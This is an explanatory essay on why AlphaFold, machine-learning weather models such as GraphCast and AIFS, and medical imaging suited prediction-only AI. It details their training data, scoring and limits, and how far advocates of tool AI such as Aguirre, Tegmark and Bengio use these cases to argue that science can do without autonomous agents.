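# Why protein folding, weather and medical imaging suited prediction-only AI

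## What is prediction-only AI, and who says science can do without autonomous AI?

A prediction-only AI system is a trained model that returns an output for a given input and takes no further action. The best-known scientific example is AlphaFold, which the company DeepMind built to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. A biologist supplies the sequence, the model returns positions for the atoms, and the biologist decides what to do next. Similarly, machine-learning weather models take the present state of the atmosphere and return its likely state some hours later, and diagnostic imaging systems take a scan, such as a mammogram, and estimate whether it shows disease.

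Some researchers who worry about autonomous AI cite prediction-only systems as evidence that science can do without it. The strength of that evidence depends on why prediction was enough in protein folding, weather and medical imaging, and on how closely the rest of science resembles those fields.

### Predictors, agents and degrees of autonomy

An agent is a system that receives a goal, then chooses and carries out a series of steps towards it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a system that operates a robotic drug-discovery laboratory as an example of an agent working within a narrow domain. If its goal were to find a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, the system would pick a batch of candidates, have the robot make and test them, and use the results to pick the next batch, without needing anyone to approve each round.

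A predictor computes y = f(x) once and stops. An agent computes an action a_t = π(g, o_1, …, o_t) at every step t, from its goal g and all it has observed so far, and the action affects what it observes next. The function π, called the agent's policy, maps inputs to outputs just as f does, so the same trained model can serve in either role. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the new observations.

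Autonomy is the degree to which a system decides and performs its next steps without a person deciding them. Bengio and colleagues break the related concept of agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence, and they treat each as a matter of degree. They say a classifier has no goal if it simply learns how likely each answer is, but has a preference if it artificially counts one class twice as heavily. By that standard, even a screening model that only returns a number has moved slightly away from pure prediction if its makers penalise a missed tumour more than a false alarm.

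AI systems for research range in autonomy from AlphaFold, which works on a problem that people chose, to a general agent that chooses its own research questions. A system that proposes the next experiment for people to run is between the two. The drug-discovery robot, which runs its own experiments within one field, is closer to the general agent.

### How a predictor learns and how people judge it

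Most predictors learn from labels, which are the recorded correct answers attached to training examples. A label might be the structure a laboratory measured for a protein, the weather that followed a given morning, or the biopsy result for a mammogram. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels. Somebody has to produce the labels first, which takes decades of work in some fields.

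A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers also run a held-out test, which uses examples kept out of training. This test can expose overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but poorly on new cases. Bengio and colleagues liken overfitting to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Developers use performance on the training set as a measure of performance on new cases, but improving it beyond some point makes the model worse on new cases.

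The test yields a score, the number people have agreed to use to judge the outputs. For a protein, it might be the average distance between the predicted and measured positions of the atoms. In general, the score is (1/n) Σ d(f(x_i), y_i), where d measures the gap between an output f(x_i) and its label y_i, and n is the number of test cases. A score lets rival groups compare their methods without arguing over personal preference, provided they agree that d measures what matters.

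A score means little without a baseline, the simpler or older method that a new model must beat. If five patients in a hundred have a disease, a program that labels everyone healthy is right 95 per cent of the time but misses every case. For weather, one crude baseline is to assume that tomorrow will be like today, and one much harder to beat is the forecast a national weather service already issues.

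A model that does well on a held-out test can still do badly in use if the data there differ from its training data, a difference called distribution shift. This can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner, or when a biologist asks about a protein unlike any in the database. If the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, the test doesn't measure how well the model handles such cases.

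How soon anyone notices such an error depends on the feedback delay, the time between making a prediction and learning whether it was right. A weather forecast for tomorrow can be checked in a day. A reading of "no cancer" may take years to prove wrong, and a predicted protein structure stays unchecked until a laboratory measures the actual structure.

### The argument from the three cases

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

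1. AlphaFold, machine-learning weather models and diagnostic imaging systems have each brought a great gain to science or its applications.
2. Each of them is a prediction-only system. People chose the problem and decided what to do with the output.
3. Systems of the same kind can do for other scientific problems what these did for theirs.
4. Therefore science does not need autonomous AI.

The conclusion can mean that some great scientific gains don't require autonomy, that most don't, or that no scientific gain does. These claims need very different evidence to support them.

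The claim about "some" follows from the first two premises alone. One sound case is enough to support it, and the other two make it more secure but no broader. To deny it, a critic would have to show that the gains were small or that the systems were more autonomous than they look.

The word "most" is justified only if the third premise holds for the bulk of science. The three cases are good evidence for that only if they are a fair sample of scientific problems, and nobody chose them at random. The answer also depends on whether one counts projects or benefits. Predictors might be enough for most projects, while most of the benefit comes from a few that need more than prediction. Critics who expect general agents to do more for medicine than AlphaFold hold roughly this view.

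The word "none" makes the claim universal, so a single field that stalls because it lacks autonomous AI would refute it. No list of successes could prove it, so it needs a general argument about what research consists of. The hardest test would be open-ended research, where the question, the method and the criteria for success are not settled in advance. Some writers think agents are the better model for such research.

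The word "need" is also ambiguous. To say that a discovery needs autonomous AI can mean that people using prediction-only AI would never make it, or only that they would make it, say, twenty years later. At least one prominent advocate rejects the first claim but accepts the second.

### Who holds which conclusion

The idea is older than AlphaFold. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term "tool AI" in May 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he agreed that a general AI built as an agent would be dangerous but thought that nobody had to build it that way. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver instead of driving the car. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that June that a tool would be similarly difficult to specify and make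 safe, and that few leading thinkers on general AI were proposing one anyway. In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems able to choose their own actions and data would outcompete those that could not. The dispute was mainly about general-purpose AI, so the success of a specialised predictor does not settle it.

More recent advocates tend to cite AlphaFold or the general idea rather than the three cases together. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, makes a broad version of the case in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*. The essay argues against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. Aguirre objects to combining high autonomy, high generality and high capability.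 He thinks systems with one or two of these can still count as tools, including an auction-bidding bot that acts by itself, but he wants guarantees that limit the scope of anything autonomous.

He writes that such tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". In science, he says, "we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist – we have those!" He thinks biologists, chemists and medical researchers should get powerful instruments and make the discoveries themselves. He admits that cures will take longer this way, which he calls "a real cost". He also allows that tools might be unable to provide some enormous benefit, but answers that humanity can wait until it knows how to build AGI safely.

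That puts Aguirre with "most", and even then he claims only that we can do without AGI, which is a weaker claim than that we can do without autonomy. He argues for it in general terms. He lists scientific prediction among the things narrow systems do well, and mentions AlphaFold in a footnote about computing, noting that it used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as the language model GPT-4. Two other footnotes slightly weaken his case. In one he concedes that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or capability tends to raise the others too, and in the other that driving a car reliably, though nominally a narrow task, takes extensive knowledge of the world.

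Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, defines tool AI in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". This includes self-driving cars, even though they act. He holds that tool AI can accomplish "almost everything that we are currently excited about using AI for", and that AGI would add little to this "at the present time". As evidence, he says that tool AI has just won a Nobel Prize for its potential in medicine. He does not name the system, but the description fits AlphaFold, for which Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared in the 2024 chemistry prize. Hassabis also describes AlphaFold as a tool for scientists, giving it as an example of building "tools or experiments to prove hypotheses" in a published conversation (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026).

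Tegmark makes broader claims in his speeches than in his writing. Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* reported that he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" at a conference in Lisbon in November 2024. Because he was speaking of AGI and his written version includes the word "almost", the fairest reading is that most of science, but not all of it, can do without autonomous AI. In the same talk, he imagined a powerful, untrusted AI that would write a tool's code to human specifications, along with a proof that people could check. The finished tool might be passive, but a very capable AI would have written it.

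According to the summary in Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, a later talk named AlphaFold and self-driving cars as examples of controllable AI, which combines no more than two of domain intelligence, generality and autonomy. By July 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark was contrasting "passive chatbots that just sit there and answer questions" with systems that pursue their own goals in the world. This contrast is much closer to the distinction between predictors and agents than his 2024 definition, under which a self-driving car is as good an example of controllable AI as a model that predicts a protein's structure.

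Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI", a system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals. Its world model generates theories and weighs each by Bayes' rule, P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory). The last factor favours short theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. An inference machine then averages over the weighted theories to estimate the probability of an answer.

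The same probabilities can guide the choice of experiments. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment can show which is right when they predict opposite results, but not when they predict the same one. The system would propose experiments expected to provide a lot of information about which theory is right, people would run or simulate them, and the results would go back into the data for another round.

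Bengio and colleagues conclude that "agentic AI may not be needed for scientific research", including research that involves experiments. Elsewhere they write more firmly that turning predictions into experimental designs removes the need for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching goals. This comes closest to the claim that no scientific gain needs autonomy, but they hedge their conclusion with "may", and they say only that specialised systems might be sufficient "for now" or could at least assist researchers. They also don't claim that science can manage with predictors like AlphaFold alone. A Scientist AI would generate the hypotheses and suggest the next experiment, so people would hand over some of the decisions but still run the experiments themselves.

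They use medical AI to illustrate narrow systems, and their discussion of scientific research draws its examples from biology, chemistry, physics, materials science and drug discovery, without mentioning weather. They cite AlphaFold as the best-known example of progress that did not require an agent. It supports that claim but gives little support to the bolder part of the plan, because AlphaFold neither proposes theories nor chooses experiments. For that part they rely on the design itself, and they acknowledge that researchers have so far tried the underlying methods only on specialised theories, short enough for a network much smaller than today's leading models to generate.

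## What did AlphaFold have to work with?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 main kinds. Biologists call each link in the chain a residue. AlphaFold's main input is the list of residues in order, and its output is the 3D position of every atom except hydrogen. DeepMind entered the first version in a public contest in 2018 and a complete redesign, AlphaFold 2, in 2020. People who cite AlphaFold as a success usually mean AlphaFold 2.

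A protein's shape largely determines what it does, but measuring that shape is slow. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) wrote that determining a single structure takes months to years. They reported that around 100,000 unique proteins had known structures, compared with billions of known sequences.

### Why an answer exists, and why search fails to find it

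A model can learn to predict structure from sequence only if the sequence largely determines the structure. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen argued that it does, as Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool (2024) recount in *AlphaFold two years on*. He hypothesized that a chain folds into its lowest-energy shape, so the correct structure for a sequence s is x* = argmin E(x, s), the shape x that minimizes the energy E. This describes many proteins well, though some have no fixed shape and others switch between two.

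In principle, a computer could find x* by trying every shape. If each residue in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. A computer that tested a trillion of them per second would need about 10^28 years. Better search methods skip most shapes, but they tend to get stuck on one with lower energy than similar shapes but not the lowest overall. They also need a formula for the energy, and researchers had only rough approximations.

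Searches of this kind rarely succeeded, according to *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, a 2026 essay by a reviewer of the AlphaFold 2 paper. The reliable method was to find a related protein with a measured structure and use it as a template. As a rule of thumb, about 25 to 30 per cent of the two proteins' amino acids had to match.

### The measured structures

AlphaFold's labels came from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free public archive of measured structures. It began in 1971 with seven structures and now holds more than 260,000, according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*. About 60,000 structural biologists have contributed, according to *RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research*. They did so for their own research, decades before anyone could use the archive to train a model like AlphaFold.

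Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on structures released by 30 April 2018. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, who rebuilt the system with open training code, put the number of structures at about 132,000 in *OpenFold* (2024). Jennifer Listgarten, a computational biologist who regards protein structure as an exceptionally lucky problem for AI, gives about 170,000 in *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data* (2023).

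Around the time of the training cut-off, *RCSB Protein Data Bank* estimated that replacing the archive would cost more than $13 billion. Listgarten quotes a later estimate of about $20 billion, which assumes $100,000 per structure. At that rate, 132,000 structures would cost $13.2 billion. *A new chapter for RCSB Protein Data Bank Molecule of the Month* (Iwasa, Goodsell and colleagues, 2025) puts the replacement cost at more than $23 billion.

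The people who run the archive have an interest in stressing its value, and other estimates are lower. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* used a cost of about $70,000 per structure and put the cost of redoing the 90,000 structures then in the archive at $1 billion to $10 billion. Even the low end of that range is far more than the cost of the computing. The reviewer's *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* estimates that training AlphaFold 2 once would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices, excluding salaries and failed attempts.

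AlphaFold 2 may not have needed the whole archive. Ahdritz and colleagues retrained their copy on random samples and scored it by lDDT, which measures how closely the predicted distances between nearby atoms match the measured ones. A perfect score is 1. The copy scored 0.83 when trained on all the data, over 0.81 with 10,000 protein chains, and 0.64 with 1,000. That last score is slightly above the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 in the 2018 contest, though on different proteins.

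The variety of the training structures mattered more than their number. A copy trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the known fold types did worse than one trained on 5,000 chosen at random. Copies trained briefly on small samples also did not learn uncommon local structures. Ahdritz and colleagues started from a finished design, which DeepMind had developed with the full archive available. Their result is encouraging for molecules with few measured structures, such as RNA, but it does not show that 1,000 structures would have been enough to invent AlphaFold 2.

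### What related sequences reveal

AlphaFold 2 also used a far larger set of protein sequences whose structures had not been measured. Reading a sequence is much cheaper than measuring a structure, and biologists had collected sequences in bulk, including from soil and seawater. One database that Jumper and colleagues used covers about 2.2 billion protein sequences, sorted into 66 million families.

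Proteins in a family descend from a common ancestor and usually keep roughly the same shape. Software can line up their sequences so that matching residues fall in the same column, which gives a multiple sequence alignment. Here is an invented example showing three columns from an alignment of four related proteins. K is lysine, which is positively charged; E is glutamate, which is negatively charged; and A and G are two small, uncharged amino acids.

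| Relative | Position 12 | Position 30 | Position 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | A | E |
| 2 | K | G | E |
| 3 | E | A | K |
| 4 | E | G | K |

Positions 12 and 57 always change together, which biologists call co-evolution, while position 30 varies independently of both. A likely reason for the paired change is that the two residues touch in the folded protein, where their opposite charges attract. If a mutation turned the K at position 12 into an E, two negative charges would repel each other and the protein might unfold, unless position 57 also changed from E to K.

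One way to measure it is mutual information, M(i, j) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]. Here p(a, b) is the share of sequences with amino acid a at position i and b at position j, and the sum runs over all pairs that occur. Mutual information is 1 bit for positions 12 and 57, because you can predict either amino acid from the other, and zero for positions 12 and 30.

In real alignments, residues can vary together without touching. If residue 12 touches 57 and 57 touches 80, then 12 and 80 can vary together too, and related proteins may share a pair of residues simply because they inherited both. In 1994, researchers proposed inferring contacts from co-evolution, but methods didn't separate direct from indirect links well enough to be useful until the 2010s, and they needed many sequences. Even a few reliable contacts between distant parts of a chain rule out most of its possible shapes.

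### From an alignment to a structure

AlphaFold 2 takes the aligned sequences themselves as input, whereas earlier methods reduced the alignment to summary statistics before passing it to a neural network. For a new protein, software first searches the databases for related sequences and aligns them. It also looks for related proteins with known structures to use as templates, though these add little unless the alignment contains few sequences.

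The network stores this information in two grids. One has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The other has a cell for each pair of residues, which encodes how the two relate in space. A stack of 48 processing blocks, which Jumper and colleagues call the Evoformer, passes information between the grids. Columns that vary together change the matching cells in the pair grid, and the pair grid changes how the network weighs the sequences.

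The blocks also push the pair grid towards describing a structure that could exist in three dimensions. Distances must obey the triangle inequality, d(i, k) ≤ d(i, j) + d(j, k). If residue 12 is 6 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) from residue 57, and residue 57 is 6 Å from residue 80, then residues 12 and 80 cannot be more than 12 Å apart. The network therefore updates the entry for each pair using the other two sides of every triangle the pair belongs to.

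A second part, the structure module, turns the grids into coordinates. It treats each residue as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation, starts with all of them at the same point, and moves them step by step into place. It can break the chain's links along the way, so all parts of the protein can move at once. Small additional networks set the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids. The whole network then runs several more times, each time taking its previous output as extra input.

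This repetition doesn't make AlphaFold 2 an agent, because the passes only refine a single answer to a single question.

During training, the error for each protein was roughly L = (1/KM) Σ_k Σ_i min(c, d_ki), where K and M are the numbers of residues and atoms, and d_ki is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atom i after the two structures are lined up on residue k. The cap c stops a few large errors from dominating. Jumper and colleagues also hid parts of the alignments and trained the network to fill them in, which taught it how sequence positions vary together without a preset formula such as mutual information.

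DeepMind then used an early version of AlphaFold to predict structures for about 356,000 unlabelled protein sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on both these and the PDB structures. This improved accuracy considerably. Listgarten points out that the extra data were not purely AI-generated, because the sequences were real.

AlphaFold 2 also returns a confidence estimate for each residue, called pLDDT, on a scale from 0 to 100. It predicts the lDDT score the residue would get if its predicted position were checked against a measured structure. The network learned to predict this score during training, when the true score was available. On 10,795 newer protein chains, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the predicted and actual scores. A second estimate gives the expected error in the position of one residue relative to another, which helps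 when each half of a protein looks right but their arrangement is uncertain. Biologists can use both estimates to decide which parts of a prediction to trust.

### The CASP contest

Long before AlphaFold, the field had agreed on a public test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved or will soon solve but have not released, so nobody can train on the answers. Competing groups receive the sequences and typically have three weeks to return predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures.

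The main score is GDT_TS, which *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines as the average of four percentages: GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4. P₁ is the percentage of residues whose central carbon atom lies within 1 Å of its measured position, and the others use limits of 2, 4 and 8 Å. A prediction with 40, 70, 90 and 100 per cent of residues within the four limits scores 75.

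Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had built a competing method, explains in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that a random guess scores around 20, a prediction with the right overall shape scores around 50, and one with all the details correct scores above 90.

Progress was slow for two decades. Accuracy on moderately hard proteins rose gradually until 2016, while the hardest remained out of reach, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. In 2018 the first AlphaFold took a clear lead on proteins without a known template, with a summed z-score of 52.8 against 36.6 for the next group, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a result lies above the average of all the entrants. However, AlphaFold was the best method on only about a third of the targets.

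In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT_TS of 92.4 and was best on 88 of 97 targets, by AlQuraishi's count. Only five of its 93 predictions fell below 70. Jumper and colleagues report a median error of 0.96 Å along the protein's backbone, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 Å.

AlQuraishi had not expected most predictions to score above 90 until the late 2020s. He checked whether the organisers had picked easy proteins, and found that they had rated that year's set harder than those of the previous few contests. He accepted their verdict that AlphaFold 2 had solved structure prediction for single protein chains, but added that it needed related sequences and did not cover every special case. AlphaFold 2 made part of his research obsolete, so he had little reason to exaggerate its success.

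The score depends on which proteins the organisers choose, so 92.4 isn't a fixed property of the system. *OpenProteinSet* reports that AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6 on 90 targets from the 2022 contest. That figure isn't directly comparable with 92.4, which is a median, because a few bad failures pull an average down more than a median.

### Checking between contests

Developing a neural network involves trying many designs and discarding most of them, so a contest every two years would be far too slow. Developers can instead test their models on held-out PDB structures whenever they like. The laboratory work is already done, so each test takes only as long as running the model and computing the score. Once the alignment is ready, AlphaFold 2 takes about a minute on one graphics processor for a protein of 384 residues.

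Ahdritz and colleagues could track accuracy throughout training on nearly 200 recent structures. Their copy of AlphaFold 2 reached about 90 per cent of its final accuracy in 3 per cent of the training time, so they could try a variant without completing a full run. Jumper and colleagues removed components of AlphaFold 2 one at a time and measured the loss in accuracy. People did the part of the research that resembled an agent's work, running a long series of trials and using each result to choose what to try next.

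Developers who keep running fast checks on the same held-out proteins can overfit the design to them, a problem that CASP helps to correct. A model may also do well on a "new" protein because its training data included a close relative. Jumper and colleagues therefore also tested AlphaFold on structures released after its training cut-off. On 3,144 chains with no close match in the training data, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å, somewhat worse than in the contest but still close to the width of an atom. Part of the increase comes from scoring whole chains, where a small mistake in how two sections fit together shifts many atoms.

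### Proteins with few relatives

AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, but having more than about 100 brings little further gain. AlQuraishi's first impression from the contest was that the number of related sequences hardly mattered, but a larger test by Jumper and colleagues showed the threshold. When they removed two large sequence databases together, the average GDT score on the 2020 targets fell by 6.1 points, mostly because a few proteins did very badly. Removing either one alone lowered the score by less than a point. AlphaFold 2 is also weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with different proteins, because it takes only one chain as input.

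AlphaFold 2's need for related sequences leaves open whether it learned how proteins fold or only how to interpret evolutionary patterns. An experiment by James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov, which Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe, suggests it learned a bit of both. Roney and Ovchinnikov removed the alignment and gave the network candidate structures, some close to the true structure and others far from it. The network's confidence estimates ranked the candidates almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.925, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers proposed that the network had learned something like the energy function E, but needed co-evolution or a template to find the right region to search.

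This explanation fits AlphaFold 2's success with artificial proteins, which have no evolutionary relatives. Designers tend to choose simple, stable folds, which leaves less to search. Antibodies are similar. Their variable parts also lack a useful co-evolution signal, and designers have done well with AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor, mostly when they fixed much of the structure and left a few loops to predict.

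AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs, which have no evolutionary history to align. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* describes a computer test in which researchers replaced every residue in a protein's binding pocket with the smallest amino acid. This removed the side chains that hold the protein's usual partner molecule in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still put the molecule in the pocket.

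The essay's explanation is that the field has nearly exhausted what co-evolution can provide, with the slow growth of the PDB a lesser cause. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, has since reported that its newer system, IsoDDE, roughly doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases. That could mean better design or more data can make up for missing evolutionary information. But the company has published few details and may have trained on private data, so outsiders can't tell which helped.

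Structure prediction for single proteins still depends on evolutionary data. Greener (2025), a structural bioinformatician, writes that true prediction from one sequence "remains elusive". Some newer models take a single sequence instead of an alignment, but they also draw on evolutionary data because they were first trained on huge collections of natural sequences.

### Several shapes, motion and folding

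AlphaFold 2 learned to return the structure most likely to appear in the PDB, which is a problem for proteins that have more than one. Researchers have sometimes obtained a second structure by giving it only part of the alignment, and Kovalevskiy and colleagues present this as a useful capability. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* instead attributes these predictions to memorization, reporting that all the shape-switching proteins studied were in the training set of AlphaFold 2's open copy. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, followed up with a version of the network trained on fewer structures and again traced some of the successes to the training set.

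Protein motion is even harder to predict. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that in the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's model of one very mobile protein fitted the laboratory data less well than the structure the experimenters had built. Newer models are trained on computer simulations of moving proteins, but they reproduce the simulations' errors. There is also no good set of measured motions to test them against.

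AlphaFold 2 also does not predict the folding pathway, the order in which a chain takes up its shape, although it predicts the final shapes of the same proteins well. Researchers have measured only a few pathways, so there is no archive of them, and the order of folding leaves no trace in the sequences of related proteins. Greener adds that it is unclear what score a model of folding should optimize.

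## What did machine-learning weather models have to work with?

GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. It uses a grid of about a million points covering the globe, 0.25 degrees apart, or roughly 28 km at the equator (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GraphCast*, 2022). At each point the model tracks five quantities at the surface, such as temperature and rainfall, and six quantities, such as wind and humidity, at each of 37 heights. That makes 227 numbers per point and about 236 million for one state of the atmosphere.

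GraphCast takes two states as input, the current one and the one from six hours earlier, which together show how the weather is changing. With time t in hours and a hat marking a prediction, one step is x̂(t+6) = f(x(t), x(t−6)). To look further ahead, the program feeds the prediction back in, so the second step is x̂(t+12) = f(x̂(t+6), x(t)). Forty steps reach ten days and take less than a minute on one specialised chip. Each step inherits the errors of the steps before it, so accuracy falls as the lead time grows. (Lead time is how far ahead a forecast looks.)

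As with AlphaFold 2's repeated passes, the loop doesn't make GraphCast an agent, because GraphCast takes no action between steps.

### Where the answers come from

In each training example, the later state of the atmosphere is the answer, so nobody has to label the data. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on data from 1979 to 2017. At four states a day, that is about 57,000 states, and almost every one is both the answer to one example and the input to the next.

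However, no instrument measures 236 million numbers every six hours. Weather stations, balloons, ships and aircraft take readings at scattered places and times, and satellites measure radiation, from which temperature and humidity have to be inferred. The complete states come from ERA5, an archive built by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 is a reanalysis, which means that ECMWF reconstructed decades of past weather with a single modern forecasting system. The technique for combining scattered readings with a forecast is called data assimilation. ERA5 uses a version known as 4D-Var, which works through the past in 12-hour windows:

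1. A physics model, which solves the equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, runs forward from the previous estimate. This gives a first guess for every grid point.
2. Software calculates what each instrument would have measured if the first guess were right. For a satellite, it calculates the radiation that such an atmosphere would give off.
3. The software compares these values with the actual measurements in the window.
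4. It then searches for a better starting state, from which the physics model's run through the window fits both the first guess and the measurements as closely as possible.
5. The improved states go into the archive and supply the first guess for the next window.

In step 4, the software minimises J(x) = (x − x_b)ᵀB⁻¹(x − x_b) + Σ_i (y_i − H_i(M_i(x)))ᵀR_i⁻¹(y_i − H_i(M_i(x))). Here x_b is the first guess, y_i are the measurements at time i, M_i runs the physics model from the starting state x to time i, and H_i turns the result into what the instruments would read. B and R_i describe how large the errors in the first guess and the measurements usually are. Suppose the first guess for one place is 10 °C with a typical error of 2 °C, and a thermometer reads 13 °C with a typical error of 1 °C. Then J = (x − 10)²/4 + (x − 13)², which is smallest at 12.4 °C, nearer the thermometer reading because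 the thermometer is more reliable.

The training data came from a physics model fitted to observations. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA5 as the output of a physical model with relatively small adjustments. Its values in places far from any instrument come mostly from the model's equations. GraphCast contains none of those equations, but it learned from 39 years of atmospheric states that largely obey them.

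Models trained on ERA5 also learn its errors. Its rainfall data have known biases, so Lam and colleagues left rainfall out of their comparison with physics-based forecasts. ERA5 also underestimates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones.

Most AI models still need data assimilation for every forecast, because they have to start from a complete estimate of the current atmosphere, which weather services produce with physics-based systems. ECMWF's AI system, AIFS, starts from the centre's own physics-based estimate. Two of Google DeepMind's newer models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, also start from ECMWF's estimates when they run on live data. Lam and colleagues wrote that their approach should not be regarded as a replacement for traditional forecasting. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, note that models that forecast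 directly from observations have begun to appear.

### Training and scoring

Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast to minimise the squared error between predicted and actual states, roughly L = (1/N) Σ_k mean[w (x̂_k − x_k)²], where k counts the six-hour steps and the weight w depends on height. They began with N = 1 step and raised it to 12, or three days, so that the network also learned to limit errors that build up over several steps. Training took about four weeks on 32 chips.

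When the outcome is uncertain, squared error favours a forecast between the possibilities. Suppose a storm eight days away has an even chance of hitting or missing a town, with winds of 30 metres per second if it hits and none if it misses. A forecast of 30 has a squared error of either 0 or 900, which averages 450. A forecast of 15 always has a squared error of 225, so it scores better, even though the wind won't be 15 in either case. For the same reason, GraphCast's forecasts become blurred at long lead times.

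Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast on 2018, a year outside its training data. They compared it with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast, which is widely considered the best of its kind. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3 per cent of 1,380 targets, made up of 69 combinations of quantity and height at 20 lead times. HRES did better mostly in the stratosphere, where the training formula gave errors the least weight. Because blurring lowers squared error, the researchers also blurred both sets of forecasts by whatever amount helped each most, and GraphCast still had the lower error on 88 per cent of targets.

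Choosing the data to score the forecasts against was harder. Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against the starting states of later HRES forecasts, because each system would have begun with an error if scored against the other's data. They also chose starting times at which both systems' inputs included observations up to the same time.

A single forecast can't show how uncertain it is, so weather services also issue ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. Google DeepMind's GenCast produces ensembles directly. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes it as a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into one possible state of the atmosphere 12 hours later. Different noise produces a different plausible state.

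The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|. Here y is the observed value, X and X′ are members drawn at random from the ensemble, and E means the average. Lower scores are better. If an ensemble's two members predict 20 °C and 24 °C and the temperature is 22 °C, the score is 2 − 1 = 1. If they predict 10 °C and 34 °C, it is 12 − 6 = 6. An ensemble therefore can't improve its score just by spreading its members wide enough to cover every possibility.

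*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) reported better results than ECMWF's physics ensemble on 97.4 per cent of 1,320 targets. The model produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes.

Developers can test a new model on a past year's weather instead of waiting for new observations. Much of this testing relies on WeatherBench, a public benchmark whose second version stores forecasts from many models and the data to check them against, all on common grids.

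### What the weather services run now

ECMWF has run a single-forecast version of AIFS since February 2025. The ensemble version, with 51 members, followed on 1 July 2025 and runs alongside the physics-based system. ECMWF trained it on ERA5 and then on its own more recent estimates of the atmosphere, from 2016 to 2023. ECMWF (2025) reported at the launch that the ensemble version outperformed physics-based models on many measures, including surface temperature, by up to 20 per cent. Its grid is coarser than the physics model's, with points about 30 km apart, but each forecast takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor.

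ECMWF upgraded both versions of AIFS and its physics model on 12 May 2026, and stopped running experimental models from outside developers. The new AIFS versions also forecast ocean waves. ECMWF reports that the single-forecast version predicts snow cover, and waves several days ahead, more accurately than the upgraded physics model. Its AI models had not predicted snow cover before.

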